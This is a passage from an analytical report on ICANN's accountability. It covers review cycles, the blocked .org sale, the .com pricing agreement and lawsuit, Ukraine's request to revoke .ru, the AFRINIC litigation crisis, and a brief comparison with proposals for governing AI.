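This would remove the main weakness of the present rule. If too few groups agreed to a delay, the review would be due, and its supporters would no longer need to assemble a coalition to object. But the draft also lengthened the normal interval. The five years would run from the board's decision on the previous report, or from 12 months after the team delivered that report if the board had not decided by then. With a year for the next review, reports could be seven years apart without any postponement:

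1 year for the board's decision + 5 years + 1 year for the review = 7 years

Two full postponements would add another two and a half years. The resulting gap of nine and a half years would exceed the nine-year gap ALAC tried to prevent.

The draft left another way to delay a review. At least five groups would have to agree on a review's topics before it began. If the committee could not agree on any, "the scoping discussion may continue", and the draft set no time limit. Three groups could therefore hold up a review without asking for a postponement. One commenter suggested a mandatory minimum scope based on the bylaws, which would solve this problem if the team could start on those topics while the groups argued about the rest.

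The draft drew 23 comments, which ICANN summarised in a second *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026). Several groups wanted to keep a separate security review because they feared that a broad accountability review would attract fewer specialists and go into less depth, but ICANN's security advisory committee called the plan a compromise that would give security issues regular attention. Other commenters worried that the scoping committee could become a gatekeeper. Its members would be leaders of the groups and representatives of the board and staff, so some of the people under review would help to choose the questions.

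The group published a substantially revised draft in November 2026, with comments open until 22 December. According to Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*, the draft proposes two regular reviews. An accountability review every five years would cover security and registration data, with separate subteams if necessary. A Structural Review would examine ICANN as a whole every 15 years, starting two years after the first new accountability review. The groups could also request reviews of urgent problems in between.

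The scoping committee could recommend a topic or a postponement, but the groups would have to approve either. A separate review of the 2026 round of new domains would begin two years after the first of those domains entered the root zone. It would cover more than competition and consumer trust. Later rounds would not automatically lead to a review.

The group plans to finish its report by ICANN's meeting in March 2027. ICANN's groups must then approve it, the board must decide on it, and the bylaws must change. The proposed timetable runs from 2028 to 2075, so the next accountability review will start at least four years late even if every step succeeds.

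### Policies that wait for the board

The board can also delay the community's policies. Volunteers spend years writing policies for generic domains, which the GNSO Council then sends to the board for approval. Under the bylaws, the board is to discuss them "preferably" by its second meeting after it receives a staff report. The bylaws set no deadline for the board's decision, and the groups that write the policies found none for the staff report either.

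In May 2026 six groups that often disagree, including registries, registrars, trademark owners and noncommercial users, jointly asked for a standard time limit on the board's policy reviews. Smigelski, Bacon and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of GNSO-Approved Policy Recommendations*, suggested a maximum of six months. They named two policies still under board review, one on domain names in non-Latin scripts that had waited since December 2024 and one on moving a domain between registrars that had waited since April 2025. They warned that volunteers would leave if they could not tell when their work would have any effect.

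At a meeting with the board that March, a speaker for the registries and registrars recalled how the board's chair, Tripti Sinha, had explained the delay. She had compared preparations for the next round of new domains to a "big truck" in front of the other work (transcript, ICANN 2026). The delay was not due to any known objection to the policies.

Sinha (2026) rejected the limit in a letter on 21 August. She argued that recommendations differ in complexity, and that a fixed deadline could interfere with the review the bylaws require. She said the board would instead report on its progress before each public meeting and put pending policies on the agenda of its workshops. Her letter gave no target date for either policy.

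Her objection has some force, since a board that runs out of time might reject a complicated policy it would otherwise have approved. But the bylaws already give the board six months to act on a review team's final report, which can also be complicated. The six groups' limit could also let the board take longer over a difficult policy, provided it voted in public for an extension, gave its reasons and named a new date.

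## State officials, governments and courts as the outside check

ICANN remained an American corporation after the 2016 transition. It must obey California nonprofit law and federal law on competition and sanctions, and people with a legal claim can try to sue it. Government officials and courts are harder to ignore than a deadline in the bylaws, because officials can take ICANN to court and courts can punish it.

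### The attorney general's powers

California's attorney general supervises the state's charities and public-benefit nonprofits. The office can investigate whether a corporation is pursuing the purposes in its articles of incorporation and sue if it is not. This power matters for ICANN because ICANN has no statutory members who could sue on its behalf. ICANN's articles commit it to "promoting the global public interest in the operational stability of the Internet", which gives the attorney general a broad standard to apply.

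During the dispute over the sale of .org, ICANN (2020) publicly accepted that it was "subject to regulation" by the California Attorney General's office. This is the only time since the transition that a state official has openly pressed ICANN to decide a particular case in a particular way.

### The plan to sell .org

In 2002 ICANN held a competition to replace Verisign as the registry for .org. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, won with a proposal to create another nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run .org. By 2018 PIR was taking in nearly $95 million a year and passing more than $48 million of it to the Internet Society, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020).

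On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society (2019) announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a newly formed private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to the *M&A 2019 Annual Review* of Morrison & Foerster, the buyer's law firm. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan to help pay for its own purchase.

The sale made sense for the Internet Society, which would have received an endowment of about $1 billion. Spending 5% of that each year would have given it $50 million, about as much as PIR was already paying it, and it would no longer have depended on a single business. The benefit to .org's users was less clear. PIR gave away nearly $50 million in 2018. Even if it had put that much towards the loan every year, repayment would have taken more than seven years before interest and tax, and the loan was due in five. PIR would have had to earn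 more, cut costs or borrow again.

PIR's contracts required ICANN's written consent to a change of control. ICANN could not withhold that consent unreasonably, but it could consider the public interest and the interests of .org's users.

### The objections

ICANN received the first letter of concern two days after the sale was announced. PIR and Ethos reported that people worried mainly about prices, free expression and the use of their data. ICANN had removed the price caps on .org only months earlier. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020). Barnley's *Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 4 other US senators write follow-up letter to ICANN* reports that a group of US senators told ICANN that more than 800 organisations and 25,000 people had signed a petition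 against the sale.

PIR offered to add binding commitments to its .org contract. It would limit price increases until June 2027, two years before the contract ended. A new Stewardship Council could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and user data. But PIR's board would have to approve the council's members, and ICANN would have to enforce the commitments.

ICANN sent PIR three rounds of questions, and the two agreed five times to extend the deadline for a decision. On 23 January 2020 ICANN received a subpoena from the attorney general, Xavier Becerra.

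### The letter and the refusal

Becerra's letter of 15 April arrived hours before the board was due to decide, according to a Register report quoted by CircleID (2020). In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Becerra (2020) told ICANN that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He argued that ICANN had chosen PIR in 2002 for qualities that PIR would lose under Ethos, and that too little was known about the firm, its investors and its plans. He asked why the Internet Society had not invited competing bids. He also objected that .org's contract favoured automatic renewal, which he thought acceptable for an operator with a good record but not for one with no record. He ended by promising to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and the nonprofit community.

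The next day ICANN extended the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April the board refused consent, with one director abstaining because of a possible conflict of interest. It gave several reasons:

- PIR would lose the protections of nonprofit status and owe duties to investors.
- The loan would benefit the buyer and the seller, not PIR or .org's users, and could weaken PIR's finances.
- Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR would not disclose each investor's exact share.
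- Nothing bound Ethos to its stated ten-year plan or stopped it from taking money out of PIR.
- The owners could come to control the Stewardship Council, and ICANN did not want to become the enforcer of PIR's duties to its users.
- Authorities in Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved its conversion to a for-profit company.

The board left PIR free to apply again. Ethos replied that the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

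### Did ICANN's own checks stop the sale?

Drazek and colleagues argued that the Empowered Community's powers influence the board even when unused. If so, the directors may have rejected the sale because they knew that angry groups could remove them or take ICANN to arbitration. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. ICANN began questioning PIR on 9 December, more than six weeks before the subpoena, and pressed it to let the answers be made public. ALAC sent formal advice, the board held a public forum on the sale in March, and several of the board's reasons for rejecting the sale matched the critics' complaints.

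But the Empowered Community could not have vetoed the sale. The board's explanation discusses the attorney general's letter in detail and never mentions the Empowered Community, arbitration or the removal of directors. This omission does not prove that these had no influence on the board, since directors would be unlikely to admit that they feared losing their seats. ICANN also risked arbitration whether it approved or refused the sale, because PIR could have responded to a refusal by claiming that ICANN had withheld consent unreasonably. The board repeatedly called its refusal "reasonable", probably with such a claim in mind.

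The timing suggests that Becerra stopped the sale. Gizmodo repeated a report, from unnamed sources, that his letter had unnerved ICANN enough to delay the decision. Domain Name Wire noted that, unlike the deal's other opponents, "the attorney general has teeth". The board said that the letter "does not alone determine or require this outcome", and the board's concerns about the debt and the Stewardship Council are valid regardless of his letter.

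Nobody outside the boardroom knows how the directors would have voted in mid-April, but Becerra's letter changed the risks they faced. Until then, the more obvious danger was that PIR or Ethos would sue if the board refused, but after the letter, the state could also have sued if it approved. His intervention probably changed the outcome, or at least made refusal much easier. The 2016 reforms helped critics to be heard, but the board's power to refuse came from an ordinary contract clause, and the credible threat of consequences came from a state official.

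### One state's official and a global public

Becerra claimed to speak for "the global Internet community – of which innumerable Californians are a part", but most people who use .org have no vote in electing California's attorney general. One critic of his letter wrote that yielding to him "undermines ICANN's independence and sets a bad precedent for the future". A reply in CircleID (2020) agreed that this was a danger, because governments that want to censor the internet would also like to influence ICANN. The reply argued that ICANN should reject the sale on its merits and take its public purpose seriously enough that regulators would have no reason to step in.

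Becerra's view was widely shared abroad, and he could cite United Nations human rights experts as well as American charities. But a later attorney general might press for something most users oppose.

Moving ICANN to another country would only change which officials had this power, because any corporation is subject to the courts and regulators where it is incorporated. A treaty could give ICANN immunity from them, but it would also stop courts from enforcing ICANN's purposes and its arbitration rulings, as they can now. The practical question is how well local law limits the officials.

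California law limits the attorney general's power, because he has to persuade a judge before he can force ICANN to act. Becerra never had to, since the board gave way, or changed its mind, before any court had considered whether ICANN's articles required a refusal. His letter wrongly put the loan at $300 million, and ICANN noted that it did not reflect PIR's latest concessions. These faults do not undermine his main argument, but they show the weakness of a check that relies on warnings.

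### The US government's agreement over .com

The US government kept an agreement with Verisign that dates from 1992 and was separate from the IANA contract. The agreement limits the wholesale price of a .com domain, allowing increases of 7% in four of every six years, and forbids Verisign from selling .com names directly to the public. NTIA wrote in *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) that lower prices "would be in the best interest of the public". The agency had tried for months to persuade Verisign to change the terms, without success. Any amendment needs Verisign's consent, and NTIA has no authority to set prices.

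NTIA had one source of leverage, the threat of not renewing its agreement with Verisign. The agreement renews automatically unless NTIA gives notice, which would lead to competitive bidding, according to a 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. But when NTIA (2024) wrote to Verisign that August about the coming talks on prices, it also said it intended to renew. It may have had good reasons, since it valued Verisign's reliability and warned that prices could rise further without the agreement. Giving up the threat before the talks, however, left it little to bargain with. The agreement renewed unchanged on 30 November 2024, and in April 2026 Verisign announced a price increase from $10.26 to $10.97, almost exactly the 7% allowed.

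### Competition law and the courts

The agreement with NTIA expressly gives Verisign no immunity from competition law, and ICANN has none either. When the Commerce Department planned ICANN in 1998, some commenters asked for immunity. The department refused, reasoning that competition law would "provide accountability to and protection for the international Internet community".

On 4 September 2026 a .com customer, Jeff Kessler, sued Verisign and ICANN in federal court in California on behalf of everyone who had paid to renew a .com domain since September 2022. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Hagens Berman, alleges that ICANN's contract with Verisign illegally restrains trade because it lets prices rise regardless of costs and gives Verisign a presumptive right to renew it. No court has ruled on these claims, but in 2010 a federal appeals court revived a similar case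 over an earlier version of the contract.

If Kessler wins, the court could order changes to the contract, which ICANN's arbitrators cannot do. But the case could take years, and it depends on a private plaintiff and a law firm willing to bear the risk. Courts also cannot help someone who dislikes a decision but has no legal right to a different one. *Single-letter .com lawsuit thrown out of court* (Murphy, 2025) reports that in 2025 a judge dismissed, for the third time, a suit against ICANN by a man who claimed the unregistered single-character .com and .net names.

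### Sanctions and Ukraine's request

American sanctions can forbid companies from dealing with particular countries or people unless the US Treasury grants a licence. This worries ICANN's users abroad, because a US foreign-policy decision could cut them off from a service that has no substitute. In 2018 CCWG-Accountability recommended that ICANN apply for licences when sanctions would otherwise exclude a qualified registrar. Michele Neylon, who runs an Irish registrar, pointed out in *Ukrainians Call for Russia to be Pulled from Public Internet* (2022) that the country domains of Cuba (.cu) and Iran (.ir) had kept working through years of sanctions.

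On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. He also asked it to help revoke the certificates that secure their websites and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. He argued that this would stop Russian propaganda and help people find reliable information elsewhere.

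ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. He replied that ICANN does not issue the certificates and that independent operators run the root servers. He also said that global policy gave ICANN no authority to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative, and that doing so at another country's request would have "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system (Neylon 2022, *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains*). Marby added that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" (Domain Incite, *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*).

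For the domains, Marby was describing a lack of permission. PTI and Verisign maintain the root zone and had the technical means to delete .ru from it. ICANN's rules allow a country domain to be removed only when it loses its eligibility, for example because the country has ceased to exist. IANA's *Retirement of a Country-code Top-level Domain (ccTLD)* allows up to ten years for an orderly shutdown. The slow pace and the factual condition for removal make the procedure much harder to use against a country.

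ICANN was right to refuse to delete .ru, even though Ukraine was the victim of the war. Deleting it would have cut off hospitals, schools and the government's Russian critics along with state propaganda, and every later government with a grievance could have cited the precedent. Neylon also feared that it would encourage Russia to build an alternative to the existing internet. ICANN's neutrality still left others free to act. Murphy (2022) reports in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains* that in March 2022, 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, backed a list of sanctioned domains and addresses that could be blocked individually. Blocking those would have left the root zone alone and allowed much narrower targets.

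The transition made the refusal easier to defend. Before 2016, NTIA would have had to authorise the deletion, so the decision would have belonged to a government that was itself imposing sanctions on Russia. But ICANN is still subject to that government's authority. Ukraine could only request the deletion, whereas a court or executive order in ICANN's own jurisdiction might have compelled it, as someone pointed out during the debate on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2022).

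### Which authority, on what trigger, and under whose review

The sale of .org supports letting a public authority intervene, while Ukraine's request supports keeping governments out. Rules can accommodate both concerns by naming the events that permit intervention. A sale, or a conversion from nonprofit to for-profit, is a suitable trigger because it is rare, easy to identify and hard to undo. Attorneys general also examined OpenAI's restructuring. Evidence that a body has abandoned its stated purpose is another suitable trigger, though it leaves more room for interpretation. The list should not include a government's wish to deny service to a whole country.

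The authority also needs a power that does not depend on the consent of the company it oversees. Becerra could sue, while NTIA could only negotiate once it had promised to renew. ICANN's consent clause also helped Becerra, because it meant ICANN had to decide by a deadline before the sale could close. If the Internet Society could have sold without asking, he would have had to find another way to undo a completed deal between organisations based outside California.

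The official's authority is the hardest part to review. Courts can review it only if a dispute reaches them, and a regulated body will often prefer to comply quietly. The rules could require the official to publish any objection with its legal basis. They could also let the body or anyone directly affected, including people abroad, ask a court for a quick ruling before the decision becomes final. In the .org case, Ethos could then have asked a court to test Becerra's argument, and users outside the United States could have presented their own views. Judges in the official's country might still share the official's national loyalties, and no private charter can stop a legislature from giving its government new powers.

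## Who captured ICANN, and how that can be shown

Critics have accused registries, governments, ICANN's own staff and wealthy litigants of controlling ICANN. Capture means steady control, so a single victory by one of these groups does not prove it. Bekele argued in CircleID that the arbitration record proves capture, because claimants win rulings and get nothing. That is evidence of weak remedies, but it does not show who controls ICANN. Different registries benefited in different disputes: a South African registry over .africa, Verisign over .web, and the registries of .org and .info over price caps.

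Each accusation needs its own test:

| Route | Ordinary influence | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Registries and registrars | ICANN hears their case and sometimes agrees | ICANN keeps accepting their terms over other groups' objections, for reasons that do not survive independent review |
| Governments | The board weighs their advice | The board keeps following their advice without examining it |
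| Staff and lawyers | They draft texts that others can change | They write the rules for challenging their own conduct, and nobody else can change them |
| A litigant | It wins a claim on the merits | It chooses who runs the body, or stops the body from acting even when its claims fail |

### The industry that pays

Registries and registrars supply well over 90% of ICANN's income of roughly $150 million a year. Most of it comes from small fixed fees on each domain that someone registers, renews or transfers. Country-code registries and the regional address bodies contribute very little by comparison.

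This dependence explains some decisions better than others. The fees do not rise with the price of a domain, so ICANN gained nothing directly when it lifted the price caps on .org in 2019. It has a clearer financial interest in adding top-level domains, because each new registry pays annual fees. In 2020, ICANN amended its .com contract with Verisign to allow higher prices, and Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. But the US government had already accepted those price increases in its own agreement with Verisign, so the payment does not prove that ICANN sold its consent.

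Critics' favourite example is ICANN's decision to lift the price caps on .org. More than 3,200 public comments opposed the change and six supported it. Those numbers overstate the opposition a little, because an association of domain investors, who profit from cheap renewals, had supplied a template letter, and ICANN's ombudsman likened many of the comments to spam. ICANN lifted the caps anyway, and the arbitrators in the Namecheap case later faulted its secrecy. Ten years before the decision, Mueller's *ICANN, Inc* had described the underlying problem, which is that ICANN develops general policies in public but negotiates the critical details of its contracts privately with the companies that will sign them.

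People also move between ICANN and the companies it oversees. Peter Dengate Thrush chaired ICANN's board when it voted to expand top-level domains in June 2011, and within weeks was running a company formed to operate new ones. Akram Atallah, who headed ICANN's domains division, left in 2018 to lead Donuts, a large registry company. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, advised Ethos Capital on its bid for the .org registry. Mike Silber, an ICANN director from 2009 to 2018, now sits on that registry's board, according to Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026).

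These careers give companies useful knowledge and contacts. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that someone discussed a job before a vote, or that officials regularly favoured their future employers. ICANN's refusal of the .org sale, despite Chehadé's involvement, is evidence against capture. The industry is also divided. Namecheap, a registrar that pays fees to ICANN, spent more than five years fighting the contract terms that registries had obtained. The evidence supports the claim that registries have a lasting advantage in contract negotiations, but does not show that they have general control over the board.

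### Governments and .amazon

The retailer Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee could issue consensus advice only if no member formally objected, and the United States at first blocked consensus. It dropped its opposition in July 2013, and the committee advised ICANN, without giving reasons, to reject the application. A committee of ICANN's board rejected it in May 2014, even though an independent expert had dismissed a formal objection on behalf of the region's people a few months earlier.

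In July 2017 a majority of the arbitrators found that the board committee had broken the bylaws by not judging for itself whether there were sound public-policy reasons to refuse the application. Consensus advice from governments created a presumption in their favour, but directors could not treat it as conclusive. The arbitrators recommended that the board promptly reconsider the application.

The board then spent almost two years encouraging talks between Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. In May 2019, with no agreement in sight, it accepted Amazon's plan for the domain over the countries' objections.

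In both the 2014 decision and the .africa case, the board accepted a government objection without looking into it, and together the two cases are evidence of excessive deference. They do not show steady government control, since both came from the same round of applications and the governments eventually lost the dispute over the 2014 decision. Bekele makes a different allegation about .africa, that ICANN itself advised the African Union to oppose her application through the committee. If true, this would mean that ICANN's staff had steered governments, which is nearly the reverse of government capture.

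The 2016 reformers worried that governments would have two chances to prevail. The Governmental Advisory Committee can give ICANN's board consensus advice, which the board can reject only with at least 60% of its votes. The committee also votes in the Empowered Community, so it could have advised the board to take a decision and then helped defeat a community challenge to it. The bylaws therefore suspend the committee's vote whenever the community challenges a board decision based on the committee's consensus advice, though governments may still argue their case in the discussion.

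A veto normally needs four supporters out of five. Removing one voter would make a challenge harder, because all four who remain would have to support it, but the bylaws lower the threshold to three in that case. No such challenge has reached a vote, so the rule is untested. In practice, governments have done little with their vote, as the July 2026 amendments and ALAC's petitions showed.

### Staff and lawyers

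ICANN's directors are part-time and face many technical decisions. Mueller argued that they have to depend on professional staff to manage information and procedure, and that the board and staff define the channels for participation and can change them. Staff draft contracts, summarise public comments and write the papers that directors use to make decisions.

Jones Day defends ICANN in arbitration and also drafts the revised rules for those arbitrations. The firm has advised ICANN since its creation, when one of the firm's partners helped write the original bylaws. It knows the procedure better than almost anyone, which is an innocent reason for it to do both jobs, but a defendant's lawyers have an interest in short deadlines for claimants and narrow access to documents, even if they draft honestly.

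Of the groups accused of capturing ICANN, its staff face the most consistent evidence, which comes from arbitration rulings. In the Dot Registry, .web and Namecheap cases, arbitrators found that staff had acted improperly or that directors had failed to check the staff's work. The beneficiaries differed from case to case, which suggests that staff were protecting ICANN's freedom to act rather than serving one outside company. This sample is biased, because decisions that staff handled well are less likely to go to arbitration.

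Staff could not write whatever rules they liked when the board needed outside consent. Other groups changed the arbitration rules in 2016 and the Grant Program amendment in 2024. Where the board needs no consent, as with the order in which staff do their work, no group has had comparable power over staff. Staff therefore come closest to meeting the test for capture, though mainly on matters of procedure. Having different lawyers draft the rules and defend the cases would remove the most avoidable conflict of interest.

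### What studies of participation can show

Mueller's 2009 comparison of reforms could establish that internet users had lost formal power. It could not show which group swayed a particular decision.

Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed 467 people involved in ICANN for *Inequality and Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2022). Respondents saw large inequalities of influence along lines such as region, language and gender, but these perceptions were only weakly related to their confidence in ICANN. The answers measure how powerful people seem to their colleagues, which can differ from what they achieve. A survey of participants also misses people who left because they thought taking part was pointless.

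A direct test of capture would be to record what each group asked for before a series of decisions, then compare the requests with the outcomes. The test would have to include matters the board never decided, because otherwise a group that prefers delay could win repeatedly without those wins appearing in the data.

### AFRINIC: how a litigant can disable a registry

The clearest example of the fourth route comes from outside ICANN. AFRINIC, a nonprofit in Mauritius, is one of the five regional address bodies. It allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean and keeps the record of who holds them. Between 2013 and 2016 it allocated 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng. These addresses use IPv4, the older and more common format. The supply of IPv4 addresses has nearly run out worldwide, so they can be leased profitably.

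On 10 March 2021 AFRINIC wrote to Cloud Innovation that the company was in breach of its agreement, according to *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*. AFRINIC then tried to reclaim the addresses, and Cloud Innovation went to court within weeks.

AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings between June 2020 and October 2023. Cloud Innovation started 32 of them, and Larus Cloud Service, another of Lu's companies, started five. Many were applications and appeals within the same dispute. The proceedings included claims for $1.8 billion in compensation and $80 million for defamation, and a request to seize 6.9 million addresses that AFRINIC had not yet allocated. In July 2021 Cloud Innovation obtained an order freezing money in AFRINIC's bank accounts. The order lapsed that October.

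More than half of Cloud Innovation's 32 proceedings ended with the company withdrawing or a court setting the application aside. An application that ended this way could still achieve its aim. One ended because AFRINIC had promised to comply with an earlier order until an appeal was over. Each filing also took time and money, and AFRINIC said its legal costs were in the millions of dollars.

Cloud Innovation had a legitimate reason to sue. Its business depended on the addresses, and a registry that can take them back should have to justify itself to a judge. *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* (Lu, 2022) reports that a judge found the company was not vexatious and was free to defend its position. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* links Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC addresses measured in use outside Africa, but whether that use breaks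 its agreement is a separate legal question.

### A registry without anyone to speak for it

AFRINIC's bylaws required at least five directors for a board meeting. By 2023 it had four, and its chief executive had left the previous November. The lawsuits had helped prevent elections, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025), though AFRINIC also had a history of internal corruption.

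In March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company's affairs. According to the Supreme Court of Mauritius in *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), the judge refused to hear AFRINIC's lawyers because no valid board had instructed them. For the same reason, a senior employee who wanted to speak for the staff could not. On 12 September 2023 the judge appointed the Official Receiver to preserve AFRINIC's assets and hold elections within six months.

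One director, Benjamin Eshun, lodged an appeal in AFRINIC's name, which suspended the receivership order. In October 2024 the appeal court held that his term had expired ten days before he filed, and that one director could not act for the company in any case. It restored the receivership and ordered elections within two months. The court applied company law conventionally, but AFRINIC had neither a working board nor an effective receiver for thirteen months.

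### The annulled election

The election finally took place in June 2025. Before it, Mauritius's company register had listed Cloud Innovation as a member of AFRINIC. Ordinary address holders are "resource members", who can vote in elections, but a member under company law may have wider powers, including a say in appointing directors. ICANN asked the court to replace the committee that vetted candidates, but on 19 June the judge found that ICANN had no standing and was not "acting reasonably and responsibly". The Internet Governance Project called ICANN's intervention "a lamentable over-reach". ICANN's general counsel still claimed victory, because the court had ordered the receiver to tell members that the registration was an error.

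On voting day, 23 June, one party claimed powers of attorney for nearly half of all address holders, according to *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet service providers. ISPA, which objected to the election, did not identify the party. A member who came to vote found that someone else was already voting in its name. The receiver annulled the election two days later, and several people complained to the police.

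Cloud Innovation then petitioned the court to dissolve AFRINIC under what AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025) called "a liquidator of its choice". On 18 July the Mauritian government designated AFRINIC a "declared company", which brought an official investigation and protected it from dissolution during the investigation. The notice, reproduced in *AfriNIC news*, cited the "spate of litigation" against the registry.

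For the next election, AFRINIC banned proxies and powers of attorney, told all of a member's registered contacts who would vote on the member's behalf, and planned to publish the list of voters. Members elected a board in September 2025, two years after the first receivership order. The NRO, the joint body of the regional registries, welcomed the result.

### AFRINIC at the end of 2026

According to AFRINIC, the receiver applied for his discharge on 8 October 2025. Cloud Innovation objected, and challenged the new directors' appointment and the review of AFRINIC's bylaws. In August 2026 AFRINIC named Silber, the former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027. The board still needed the receiver's consent to appoint him.

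Cloud Innovation's name returned to the Mauritius company register on 9 October 2026. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that the company relies on an order of 11 June 2025 telling the registrar to add it as a member of AFRINIC. AFRINIC cites the oral ruling made eight days later, which described the company as only a resource member. AFRINIC's receiver has demanded that the entry be removed.

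The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is also still pending. In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the case as a party, according to AFRINIC (2026). CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* says a hearing is expected in February 2027, citing an unnamed judge.

For five years Cloud Innovation has kept the addresses that AFRINIC wanted back, and for much of that time AFRINIC had no board that could try to recover them. On this decision, the one that mattered most to the company, AFRINIC's paralysis helped it about as much as control would have. But Cloud Innovation has not captured AFRINIC in the sense of running it. The elected board opposes the company, and the receiver has continued to allocate addresses over its objections.

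The dispute may also involve ICANN more directly. A company controlled by Lu made ten of the 16 African applications in ICANN's 2026 round of new domains, according to CircleID's *ICANN’s New gTLD Round Draws 16 African Applications*.

### Who owns the news about it

Lu's group has an interest in BTW Media, one of the most prolific outlets covering AFRINIC. BTW Media also publishes commentaries on ICANN, including some on PTI, the Empowered Community and the Namecheap ruling. CircleID's *The Misinformation War Over Africa’s Internet Registry* found 406 posts in BTW Media's AFRINIC category, and a statement on the outlet's pages that Lu's company, LARUS Ltd, owns it. BTW Media's *Larus Media Group must prove that media reach converts into durable pricing* acknowledges that some of the outlet's pages state this ownership, and that covering LARUS creates a "related-party perception challenge".

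The sources on the other side are not neutral either. Cloud Innovation had sent the CircleID article's writer a letter threatening legal action over earlier coverage, and AFRINIC wrote its list of cases as a defendant. Nkosi relies heavily on papers that Cloud Innovation published. The 2024 appeal judgment is the safest source on the board's collapse, because it sets out both sides' arguments and the facts they did not dispute.

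Few others cover this subject, so judges, officials and journalists who search for it may mistake many articles from one owner for broad agreement. The articles can still be accurate, and readers can check BTW Media's points about ICANN's bylaws against the bylaws themselves.

### Divided power and its price

ICANN's defenders can argue that its divided board seats and high voting thresholds have worked against capture. Ten years after the transition, no outside group has taken over the board. A company that wanted to would have to win over the Nominating Committee and several bodies with different interests.

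However, the same divisions also make inaction hard to challenge. ALAC could not find one ally to enforce a deadline that the board had openly missed. A group that benefits from the existing contracts does not need a board majority if its opponents cannot form one. This favours registries, whose contracts normally renew, and staff, who keep working while the groups disagree.

AFRINIC's collapse shows a related weakness. Its board needed a quorum of five, which protected members against a small faction but left no one able to act once too few directors remained. ICANN's bylaws reduce this risk by setting the quorum at a majority of the directors then in office and by keeping directors in office until their successors are ready. ICANN also has no members under company law, so a litigant could not gain power over it through a disputed entry in a register of members.

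## Where AI firms differ from ICANN

Some people have suggested ICANN as a model for governing AI. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called it "another potential model" alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, in an op-ed quoted by Axios (2024). Two years later he proposed an American-led forum to set safety standards, this time citing the nuclear agency, aviation safety rules and international financial standards (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

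### Mok and Bekele

In February 2026, Chris McElroy, a veteran of several internet governance working groups, published 21 questions in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. One was whether AI is easier or harder to govern because it has no root. Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar who sits on ICANN's Nominating Committee, replied in CircleID in early March with *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*

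Mok argued that ICANN was created in unusually favourable conditions. The US government wanted to hand over the internet's central records, and a community of engineers was ready to take them on. People wanted "one world, one Internet", but he doubted that any sane person wants one world with one AI. Most users and governments would prefer more suppliers. He thought that AI governance was starting out heavily captured by companies and directed by governments, with no room left for civil society. He considered ICANN's accountability flawed but did not accept McElroy's description of it as "performative".

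Sophia Bekele answered in CircleID on 6 March. She took Mok to be offering ICANN as a model, and cited the arbitration cases in which claimants won rulings but not the domains they wanted. She also argued that ICANN's mandate was too narrow for AI, since it looks after an address book and has no say over content or data. She wanted any AI institution to have:

- a forum that can examine misconduct outside the boardroom;
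- safeguards against procedural traps such as the estoppel rule that ended her own lawsuit;
- a lasting record of the evidence, even if the courts refuse to hear a case;
- a role for developing countries in writing the rules.

Mok commented the next day that Bekele had misread him, and that he thought he had made it clear "that ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance". The only lesson he drew from ICANN was that AI governance should involve more groups, because ICANN had at least included civil society from the beginning. On 12 March Bekele defended her reading by quoting a LinkedIn post from July 2024 in which, she said, Mok had called ICANN a "potential model". The first sentence she quoted is almost identical to one in Altman's July 2024 op-ed. Mok was probably passing on Altman's words, so the sentence is poor evidence of his own view.

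The two therefore agree that AI needs something other than a copy of ICANN. Bekele is right that winning claimants often got little, but "performative" does not describe the Grant Program dispute, in which the board changed its plan because it needed votes. ICANN has also met her first demand since 2016, when new rules let claimants challenge its staff. Her examples most clearly call for the power to cancel a decision by binding order, but her list leaves it out.

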